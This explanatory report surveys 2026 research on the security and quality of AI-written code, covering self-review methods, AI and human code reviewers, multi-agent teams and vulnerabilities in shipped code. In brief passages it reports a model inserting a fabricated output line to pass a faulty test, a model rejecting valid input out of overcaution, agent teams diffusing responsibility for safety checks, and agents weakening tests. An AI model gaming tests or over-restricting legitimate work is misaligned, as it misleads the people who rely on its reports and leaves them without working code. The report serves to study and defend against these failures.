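Sun and colleagues found that agents can often identify their own flaws when asked, so self-review is an obvious next step. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) tests SecGent, a method that is meant to keep a model's tests independent of its code.

SecGent first finds five CWE entries that seem relevant to the task. The model then writes a functional test and a security test, and after that writes the program without seeing the tests. If a test fails, the model receives the error message and can revise the program up to twice. SecGent keeps a revision only if it makes a failing test pass without making the other test fail. Apart from the CWE search, this takes at most five model calls per program.

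The researchers used 119 short programming tasks and judged the results with the benchmark's own tests. They also tried a simpler arrangement in which a reviewer agent reads the code and approves or rejects it. The table gives the functional-and-secure rates for three of the five models:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemma 4 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 81.2% | 49.9% | 54.6% |
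| Reviewer agent reads the code | 87.9% | 64.2% | 56.5% |
| SecGent without test feedback | 89.4% | 72.3% | 65.0% |
| SecGent with test feedback | 92.1% | 77.1% | 66.2% |

Most of SecGent's improvement over a plain request came when the model received descriptions of likely weaknesses, before any test ran. Feedback from the tests added one to five points.

That feedback mainly repaired programs that did not work. Across all five models, SecGent kept 291 revisions. Of these, 71 turned a failing program into one that was both functional and secure, and in 66 of those the original program had not worked. Only 10 revisions made a program secure without repairing its function.

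Another 11 revisions each spoiled a program that had been functional and secure, mostly because a test was wrong. One test required a directory listing to include the directory's own name, which the listing command does not print, so the model added a made-up line to the output to pass. In five other cases, the security test rewarded unsafe behaviour.

Security advice can also make a model reject legitimate input. In one task, the program had to store values in a web header, including the visitor's preferred languages, without letting an attacker insert extra lines. Qwen3-Coder received CWE descriptions and a general request for secure code, but not SecGent's tests. Four of its five programs blocked the attack but accepted only one language at a time, so they rejected the valid value `en-US, en;q=0.9`. These four passed the security tests, and only a functional test with a realistic value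 exposed the mistake.

Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar trade-off on 48 of the tasks. When the researchers asked it to verify that its code worked, 94.2% of the programs worked, and 86.7% both worked and were secure. When they asked for security as well, the share that both worked and were secure rose to only 87.9%, while the share that worked fell to 88.8%.

### What a second model could add

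Different models avoid different flaws, which suggests using one to check another. In the Last Secure Code Benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that the best of six models secured 113 of the 450 tasks, while 198 tasks were secured by at least one model. All six secured the same 19 tasks, and another 62 were each secured by only one model.

A user choosing among the six models' programs could get secure ones for at most 198 tasks. To reach that number, the user would have to run all six agents on every task and pick a secure program whenever one existed. Wu and colleagues knew which programs were secure only because they had run the hidden attacks. Choosing perfectly between the programs from the two leading models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, would yield secure programs for 162 tasks. Some of the gain may come from having more attempts rather than different models, since each model tried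 each task only once.

No model reviewed another's code in this comparison, so the figure doesn't measure how well a review would work. A reviewer might overlook flaws that a perfect choice would avoid, but its comments could also lead to a secure program on a task where all six models had failed alone. The one-sentence security reminder is also simpler than adding a second model. With it, GPT-5.6-Sol alone secured 208 tasks, more than a perfect choice among all six models without the reminder.

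When several models review the same code, letting them read one another's comments can make their reviews less useful. *MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checked the destination of an extracted file with a function that fails if the file does not exist yet. One model reviewed the program's security and another its functionality. After reading the security comments, the functionality reviewer also wrote about security and missed the error.

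With the older model GPT-4o, 80.7% of programs worked after a plain request, but only 62.2% did when the reviewers shared a discussion. The paper's own method, MACGEN, passes only short written results between roles, and 79.8% of its programs worked. The two methods differ in other ways, so separate reviews may not explain the whole gap.

### How AI reviewers do on real pull requests

Companies also sell AI reviewers that comment on pull requests. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine review systems on 174 pull requests from open-source Python projects. Each pull request had introduced a defect that developers later fixed, and they kept only defects that a language model judged detectable from the code.

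The study measured the share of known defects that each system found and the share of its comments that were useful, the closest equivalent here to precision. A comment counted as useful if it identified the known defect or made another valid suggestion. The best two systems, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about 33% of the defects after criticizing and revising their own reviews. They found nearly half of the high-severity defects but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

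Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by its comments would probably be satisfied, unaware of how many defects it had missed. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing a reviewer on known defects before adopting it.

The exact figures are uncertain because language models judged the comments. On a sample of 60, the main judge agreed with the majority of three developers 71.7% of the time. Most of the defects were logic errors, so the results provide little evidence about vulnerabilities. Newer models may do better than those tested.

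Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide what to merge. However, Meta lets an AI reviewer approve some changes without a person, according to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), but only if the model rates its confidence that the change is safe at 8 or more out of 10.

### How often developers act on the comments

The share of comments that developers act on varies widely, partly because researchers define it differently. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or wrote that they had dealt with the problem. By this definition, 70.7% of the comments (37,512 of 53,086) were useful.

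Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, used a stricter measure in 300 projects, counting how often developers adopted the code that a reviewer suggested. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the adopted human ones did.

Companies' figures for their own reviewers vary just as much. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a rate of 73.8% at the home appliance maker Beko. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate of about 40% for an internal tool at Google, which also sells an AI reviewer. None of these rates shows how often the reviewer was right, because someone can close a discussion without changing anything or change the code without fixing the problem.

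Developers rarely explained why they left a comment unresolved. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues found had any reply. In the replies they examined, developers most often said that the suggestion was incorrect or that they had chosen the design on purpose. Comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to lead to action, while long comments were less likely to. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also complained of wordy comments, missed problems and advice that ignored relevant code outside the pull request.

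There is very little evidence on how well AI reviewers handle code written by agents. In Zhong and colleagues' data, AI reviewers started 155,397 discussions, but only 928 concerned agent-written code. In 94% of those, the agent was reviewing its own work.

### Why several agents may check less than one

Dividing a project among many agents can reduce checking, even though it should leave more capacity for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

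With the strongest models, the team's program caught far fewer cases than the single agent's. The difference was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and 36 for Claude Opus 4.7, but only about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of the five models. How a model behaves when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

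Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Programmers in the team usually worked only on their own part. They were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program, to notice harmful results, and to fix the ones they noticed.

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers compared runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the complete program, found harm and tried to fix it. If those behaviours explain an arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team, the advantage should shrink in this comparison. The table shows the results for the sepsis task, in percentage points of cases caught:

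| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage among runs with similar behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. They account for much less of it on the news task, where the link between the behaviours and better results was consistent only for Opus 4.7. The comparison can't prove that the behaviours caused the better results.

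Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped only with some models. The most reliable arrangement made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The written requirements seem to have worked by making the agents more cautious, since agents who had them did not test more often.

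The study covers only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. It also measured how agents weighed safety against cost and did not check their code for vulnerabilities. A team working on the document importer could still adopt the same arrangement at little extra cost. The manager would write down who may see which documents, and one agent would test complete imports with malicious archives and be allowed to fix whatever it found.

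## What human reviewers should look at

Human reviewers are most useful for answering questions that can't be answered from the code, such as who may use a feature and which data may leave the company. They also catch faults that tests miss. In one experiment, maintainers rejected about half of the agent-written code that had passed its tests. But reviewers seldom comment on security when they review agents' work, and most agent-written changes receive no human comments.

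### Whether maintainers would merge code that passes

The clearest comparison between tests and human judgement comes from METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited four maintainers of the open-source Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. They reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) that five models had written for 95 real problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

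METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that human developers had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks therefore scores 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

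For each rejection, the maintainers chose a main reason: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. Even when METR counted every patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still only about half what the tests suggested, so fussiness doesn't explain the gap.

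The comparison with people is unequal. Human developers usually revise their work after feedback, while each agent had a single attempt, but METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the evidence on whether the gap was growing was weak.

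Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks and specified what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Claude Opus 4.8, the highest-scoring model in June 2026, averaged 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition, which developed the benchmark, sells the coding agent Devin. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0, so these scores are out of date for current models. They still suggest that the problem persisted in models newer than those in METR's study.

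### What people notice and AI reviewers miss

Human and AI reviewers differ most on instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which no compiler or ordinary test can check. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 1,962 valid concerns that people had raised about changes to such files. They had Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code review the same changes with access to the whole repository. The three agents raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the human concerns.

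The agents mostly missed false statements, outdated content and rules that the project did not need. For example, one instruction file told agents to build the program with a version of the Go language that did not exist when the rule was written. A reviewer needs knowledge from outside the file to notice this.

These percentages do not apply to reviews of code. Each agent ran its ordinary review function on the whole pull request, and most pull requests that change an instruction file also change other files, so the agents had much else to comment on. The measure also excludes any valid concerns that the agents raised and people missed.

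Human reviewers' comments on code cover a wider range than AI reviewers' comments. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects, while people also asked why the code worked as it did, requested tests and shared knowledge about the project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, such as enforcing a project's conventions or explaining its context. An agent may have no other way to learn these things if nobody has written them down.

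People raise security in a small share of their review comments. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) sorted about 19,000 review comments on agents' pull requests by subject. Functional changes accounted for 38.5%, style for 10.3% and security for 2.9%. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), which draws on 18,000 code reviews, security accounted for 19.1% of expert reviewers' comments. The two studies use different categories, so the figures are only roughly comparable. A low share could mean that few changes had security flaws rather than that reviewers missed them.

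### How much human review agents' changes get

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in open-source projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. That figure is misleading on its own, because many people's pull requests also go unreviewed. This table, calculated from the study's counts, compares the two in projects that had both:

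| Who reviewed it | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

People commented on about 30% of all the pull requests in each column, but the kinds of comments differed. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with less than 2% on people's pull requests. The rest include remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), so the share of pull requests in which people examined the code is probably lower than 30%.

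A merge is therefore weak evidence that somebody checked the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged pull requests by agents, all with at least one human comment. Of these, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had requested or made a correction. Reviewers asked the agent for changes in 7.7% and corrected the code themselves in another 7.7%.

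A rejection is not much more informative. Of the 353 rejected pull requests in the study, 35.7% had clearly failed on technical grounds. Another 31.2% ended for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no recorded reason. Unsurprisingly, studies disagree on whether projects accept agents' pull requests more or less often than people's. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that many of these studies even use the same dataset.

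### What reviewers pay attention to

In an experiment that Perry and colleagues published in 2023, developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The result raised the concern that AI assistants make programmers overconfident.

More recent evidence suggests that developers often doubt AI-written code but do not reliably check it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini CLI. Most rated their trust in AI-written code between 4 and 7 out of 10, and many described specific security worries. Yet none of the 14 mentioned security in their first request, and only two found a flaw that the task had not pointed out.

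One developer asked the agent for a feature that lets users edit their profiles. The agent's code took the user's identity from the submitted form instead of the login session, so anyone could edit anyone else's profile. She noticed this immediately, although she had less experience than several developers who missed flaws. A second developer waited until the agent had finished, then asked it whether any security concerns remained. Its answer included a risk he had not considered.

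Bappy and colleagues conclude that developers have moved from preventing flaws as they write code to reacting to them in review, where security competes with time pressure. The study had only 14 participants in an artificial setting, so it cannot show how common this is. One participant was satisfied with his result but said he would not have been satisfied with it at work.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions on real projects, from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in 45.7% they corrected or rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3%.

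Users pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code, so they were not simply accepting whatever it produced. But users can object only to problems they notice. They will probably complain within minutes about a button that does nothing, but they may not notice a missing permission check for years.

Baumann and colleagues also ran the scanner Semgrep on the saved changes. It reported 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines in changes written almost entirely by agents, and 0.12 in changes written entirely by people. The overall rate was 0.13, so the agent-written changes must have contributed only a small fraction of all the added lines, which weakens the comparison. The human-written changes may also include large generated or imported files, which would lower their rate.

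### An order for the review

None of these studies compares review orders, so the order below is a judgement. It puts first the flaws that could do the most harm and that other checks are least likely to catch. The last column describes the evidence for each step.

| Look at | Question to answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission | Who may do this, and which line checks it? | Measured: agents often omit unstated access rules |
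| 2. Data | What can leave the system, including through logs and reports? | Measured: agents almost never protect data without being told |
| 3. Destinations | Which files and network addresses may the program reach? | Measured: agents rarely restrict addresses |
| 4. New dependencies | What is each new library for? | Measured for one security prompt; otherwise judgement |
| 5. Changes to tests | Has any check become weaker? Do the new tests fail on the old code? | Gaming measured, but its rate in ordinary work is unknown |
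| 6. Error handling | What happens if a value is missing or an operation fails? | Measured: linked to agents' later failures |
| 7. Duplication | Does the project already have code for this? | Growth measured; harm uncertain |
| 8. Module boundaries | Would the next likely request change one place or many? | Mostly judgement |

In the first three steps, the reviewer writes down the policy before reading the code, asking the owner for it if nobody has stated it, and then looks for the line that enforces it. If there is no such line, the reviewer has found a flaw without thinking of an attack. This works better than reading the code from top to bottom, because no line of code shows that a check is missing.

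A list of new libraries takes little time to read and can reveal features that nobody requested. In Andročec's experiment, agents added login libraries to applications that had no users.

Reviewers can check the agent's new tests as Lu and colleagues do, by running them on the original code and requiring them to fail. A test that passes before the change cannot show that the change works. Reviewers also need to check existing tests separately for the signs of gaming described earlier, such as weakened assertions.

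Reviewers checking error handling should mainly look for code that silently substitutes a default for a missing value. This step comes before the two about tidiness because the CodeThread experiment linked later failures to changes in error handling but not to changes in complexity.

The evidence that agents overlook existing code is more limited. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which agents often ignored opportunities to reuse code, but the study covers only one project.

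FrontierCode gives an example of a problem with module boundaries. The task was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and print every warning in the program through it. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error output. Users see the same text, but if a developer later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of these warnings will be saved. The maintainer thought this was serious enough to block a merge, although maintainers of other projects might accept it.

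### A feature that fetches any address

Suppose the owner of the document library asks an agent to let editors add a web page by pasting its address. This constructed answer looks reasonable:

```python
def add_web_page(url, user):
    require_editor(user)
    response = requests.get(url, timeout=10)
    response.raise_for_status()
    text = strip_tags(response.text)
    search_index.add(url, text[:80], text)
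```

The function checks that the user is an editor, downloads the page and adds its text to the search index. Different checks give different impressions of it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Test: a public page becomes searchable | Passes |
| Test: a missing page produces an error | Passes |
| Test: a user who is not an editor cannot add a page | Passes |
| Scanner | May warn that a user controls the address, or report nothing |
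| Question: which addresses may the server contact for a user? | No line limits them |

The server makes the request from inside the company's network, so it may be able to open pages the editor cannot. An editor could submit `http://payroll.internal/salaries` and read the salaries in the search results. On some cloud services, a server can also request its own temporary access keys from an internal address.

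A scanner's warning would be correct here but easy to dismiss, because the feature is meant to fetch addresses that users supply. To judge the warning, a reviewer needs to know which addresses the company wants to allow. A scan that reports nothing is weak evidence that the code is safe. In *Broken by Default* (2026), the scanner CodeQL detected none of 90 vulnerabilities that a formal proof tool had confirmed. The models that had written the code recognized 70 of the 89 vulnerabilities they reviewed, so it is also worth asking the agent to review its code.

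If the owner decides that the server may contact only public websites, the repaired function must look up the IP address for each hostname, reject private addresses, and connect to the same address it checked. It must repeat these steps for every redirect, because `requests.get` follows redirects automatically.

Reviewers can test the repair with three kinds of address: a private address such as `http://10.0.0.5/`, a public-looking domain name that resolves to a private address, and a public page that redirects to a private address. A repair that only rejects addresses containing `localhost` would fail all three tests. An owner who cannot read the code can still ask to see a test in which the server refuses to fetch a page from the internal network.

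### When there is more code than people can read

Reviewing every change this carefully may be impossible. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since agents' pull requests became common in their projects. These are impressions rather than counts, and the researchers recruited partly from projects known to receive such pull requests, but a heavier review workload is plausible.

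Smaller changes are one remedy. The respondents were more willing to review an agent's pull request if it had a limited scope, explained its reasons and came with evidence beyond the automated checks. They also wanted a person to answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. Because the survey covers only reviewers' preferences, it doesn't show whether they find more flaws in smaller changes.

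Splitting up a change helps most when it separates a risky part from a routine one. Yang and colleagues found that 69% of the pull requests that changed instruction files also changed other files, typically four. A reviewer focused on the new feature could easily overlook a new rule that will affect all of the agent's later work. A team could require separate pull requests for instruction files, permissions and new libraries. But very small pieces can hide some flaws, which become visible only when the reviewer sees how the pieces connect.

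Reviewers can also check a plan before the agent writes any code. A plan can state who may use the feature, what data it handles, which addresses it contacts, which existing functions it will reuse and what happens if something fails. Correcting a sentence in a plan takes much less work than correcting a finished program. Agents seldom stop to ask questions, so the user has to request the plan. This recommendation is based on judgement rather than direct evidence. Reviewing the plan also doesn't replace reviewing the code, because models sometimes plan the right defence and then leave it out.

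Teams can also spend more review effort on riskier code. They may have to do this deliberately, because the developers in the study by Bappy and colleagues trusted routine and security-critical code about equally. The length of a change is a poor guide to its risk. For example, the fix that stopped syft from printing a password altered only two labels. A better guide is whether the code touches sensitive areas such as logins, private data, uploaded files or outside addresses.

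Suppose a team has ten hours a week to review 50 changes. Dividing the time equally gives each change 12 minutes. If eight of them touch something sensitive, the team could spend 45 minutes on each of those and still have almost six minutes for each of the other 42. In the short reviews, reviewers should first confirm that the change is low-risk, because an agent asked to reword a button may also have edited a permission check.

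## What the record of shipped code shows

AI coding tools have introduced flaws in thousands of public projects, and more than a fifth of the flaws researchers traced are still in the code. Projects that adopt these tools also end up with more complex code than similar projects that don't, largely because their programs grow faster. It is harder to tell whether agents' changes cause more bugs than people's, because much AI-written code isn't labeled as such.

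### Flaws in 302,579 AI-written commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 302,579 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin in 6,299 popular public projects. It tracks flaws from the commit that introduced them to the latest version of each project.

The researchers identified the commits by labels in Git, the system that records a project's changes. Many tools commit under their own account or add a line naming themselves as co-author. Two of the researchers checked 100 random commits by hand and confirmed 99. The project containing the other one had gone offline. The check relied on the same labels, so it doesn't show how much of a labelled commit a person wrote.

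The researchers ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit. They counted a problem only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

| Type of problem | Problems introduced | Share of all problems | Commits that introduced any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 27,677 |

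Code smells are signs of poor structure, such as unused variables, rather than errors. The tools found many problems in total, but about 91% of the commits introduced no detectable problem, and only 1.7% introduced a security problem. The correctness problems average more than 17 per affected commit, and over four-fifths of them are undefined names. One forgotten definition can trigger a warning everywhere the name appears, so the number of separate mistakes is probably much smaller. About 14% of the problems the researchers checked by hand were false alarms.

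Some of the security problems were serious. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot wrote a database query that included a table name supplied by the user, which could let an attacker add their own commands. A maintainer removed the flaw several weeks later.

Of the 464,900 problems that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version. The share was 22.8% for problems more than nine months old and 21.3% for those less than three months old. If developers removed problems at a steady pace, a smaller share of the old ones would remain. The similar shares suggest that developers remove many problems early and tend to leave the rest, although the older and newer problems may come from different kinds of projects.

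Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written code with human code, because commits without a label may also contain AI-written code. Human developers might leave just as many problems behind, or more.

The researchers found that the AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

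### Comparisons with people in the same projects

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared labelled AI commits with other commits in the same projects. It measured how often developers reverted (undid) each kind, and how often an AI commit was the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it.

| Tool | AI commits reverted | Human commits reverted | Bug-fix ratio |
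|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

The bug-fix ratio is AI commits' share of the last changes made before bug fixes, divided by their share of all commits. If an agent made 30% of a project's commits and the last change before 10% of its bug fixes, the ratio is 0.33. A ratio below 1 suggests that AI commits cause fewer bugs on average than other commits.

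This is the most favourable evidence for agents in the record, but it counts only bug fixes by people, so it misses any mistake that an agent made and an agent later repaired. Such repairs could be common, since 55.4% of Claude Code's commits in these projects mention fixing a bug. AI commits are also probably newer than human ones on average, so their bugs have had less time to be found.

Unlabelled AI code also weakens the comparison. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining several methods, but a search for the tool's own account found only 3.3% of them. Another dataset contains 814,522 pull requests opened by Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its label. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Codex's command-line version adds no trackable label by default, and developers erase labels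 when they combine several commits into one. Some of the commits counted as human in any such study are therefore AI-written, which can hide a real difference between the groups.

Other comparisons are less favourable to agents. *Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability* (Joshi, 2026) examined 321,986 pull requests by agents and people. Code that agents had changed was more likely to contain code smells after the merge, although typical values on other measures of maintainability were broadly similar. Developers also returned to the agents' code more often over the next two months. They may have been repairing it or building on it.

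### Trends that coincide with AI adoption

Companies that analyse code have published larger studies of how software has changed since AI tools spread. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes GitClear and GitKraken's analysis of 623 million code changes made from 2023 to 2026. Both companies sell tools to software teams, and GitClear benefits from concern about code quality because its product measures code changes.

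The study found that duplicated code rose by 81% from the period before AI tools, while moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of reuse, fell by 70%. Revisions of code more than a year old fell by 74%. Error masking, in which a program catches an error without dealing with its cause, rose by 47%. Similarly, the most common problem in Liu and colleagues' data was code that catches every kind of error at once.

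These trends don't show that AI caused the changes, because other things changed in the same years. Companies may have started more new projects, which have little old code to revise, or cut the staff who looked after older systems. The mix of companies in the data may also have shifted.

In the study, AI-assisted commits make up a quarter of the total, and moved code fell by 70%. If all commits were about the same size, the AI-assisted ones moved no code, and developers otherwise worked as before, moved code would have fallen by only 25%. To produce the reported drop, the other three-quarters of commits would also have to move 60% less code. Either developers changed how they work without AI, or AI-assisted commits are much larger than the rest, or the study failed to detect many AI-assisted commits.

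The Software Improvement Group (SIG), which sells assessments of software quality, has studied 30,000 business systems. It found about twice as many violations of security rules in AI-generated code as in human code, according to *AI coding tools raise debt & security risks, SIG warns* (Lagonsin, 2026). The article doesn't explain how SIG told the two apart or whether it compared similar kinds of code. The kind of code matters because code that handles logins or uploads can break security rules in more ways than code that formats a report.

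SIG also found that 86% of all the code in its study fell below its recommended rating for maintainability. AI generated only 1.9% of the production code, so if that figure is even roughly right, people wrote nearly all of the substandard code. SIG sets the rating itself and sells help with improving it, so the 86% may reflect SIG's choice of standard as much as the quality of the code.

### Projects before and after adoption

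A stronger method is to compare projects that adopt an AI tool with similar projects that do not. Researchers measure both groups before and after the adoption date and subtract one change from the other:

effect = change in adopting projects − change in matched projects

They usually apply this to logarithms, which turns the result into a percentage. Suppose complexity rises by 70% in the adopting projects and by 20% in the matched ones. The effect is 1.70 / 1.20 = 1.42, or 42% more complexity than expected. The comparison removes any trend that affects both groups equally and any lasting differences between individual projects.

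He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied the method to 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. They took the first appearance of a Cursor instruction file as the adoption date. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects with the same main programming language and a similar history of activity. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, did the same for projects that began to receive pull requests from autonomous agents. The table shows the average effect of adoption in both studies:

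| Tool adopted | Projects | Lines added per month | Static analysis warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 806 | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Agents, no earlier AI editor | 401 | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Agents, after an AI editor | 117 | −6% (not significant) | +19% (not significant) | +43% |

In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. That gain disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

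Both quality measures are totals for the whole program, so they rise when the program grows. He and colleagues found that program size accounted for most of the increase. Among projects with similar size and growth, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was about 9% higher with Cursor. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the amount of code rather than its quality, although the owner still has to maintain all of it.

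The method can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes that happen at the same time. For example, a team might adopt Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature, which would have made the program more complex anyway. He et al. found no sign that the two groups were diverging before adoption, but Agarwal et al. did. In the projects that already used an AI editor, complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't have caused all of the 43% increase.

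Developers in the matched projects may also have used chatbots or other tools that left no trace, so the comparison is not between AI and no AI. The data end in August 2025 for Cursor and November 2025 for the agents, before the release of today's leading models.

A third study, *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026), was more reassuring. It checked 74 Java projects that had adopted agents, and 77 matched projects, for larger design faults such as circular dependencies, where two parts of a program each need the other. In the six months after adoption, the code grew 12.8% more than expected, but the number of faults hardly changed (+1.1%, well within what chance could produce).

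The number of faults per 1,000 lines fell by 6.7%, but Larsen and Moghaddam conclude that the design did not improve, because adding code can lower the rate without repairing anything. For example, a project with 300 faults in 100,000 lines has 3.0 per 1,000, and adding 12,800 faultless lines lowers that to 2.7. Still, the agents added a lot of code without a detectable increase in these faults, at least in the first six months.

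Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, compared the agent projects with and without instruction files such as AGENTS.md. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. This seems to conflict with the controlled experiments described earlier, but those found no clear effect on success and did not measure complexity.

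There are good reasons to doubt that the files caused the difference. Only 3.8% of the projects with them added the first one before the month they adopted agents. The researchers acknowledge that teams that write instructions may be more careful or use better models. The difference could also be due to chance, since it is 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of roughly 0.14 if the two estimates are independent.

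### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* counts vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced into public software. Its dashboard covers 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026 and lists 78 cases from 46,831 security advisories. Of the 78 cases, 43 are critical or high in severity.

The tracing works backwards from the repair, as the project explains in its description of Vibe Security Radar:

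1. Find the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. Use Git's history to find the earlier commit that wrote the faulty lines.
3. Check that commit for the label of an AI tool.
4. Have a language model judge whether the commit really introduced the vulnerability.

The count misses every case in which one of these steps fails. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix to examine, and closed-source programs are excluded. Many AI commits also have no label. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the project's Hanqing Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, which runs an AI agent through chat services. It has more than 300 advisories and seems to be largely AI-written, but the team could confirm only about 20 of the advisories as AI cases. Zhao estimates that the true total is five to ten times the number detected.

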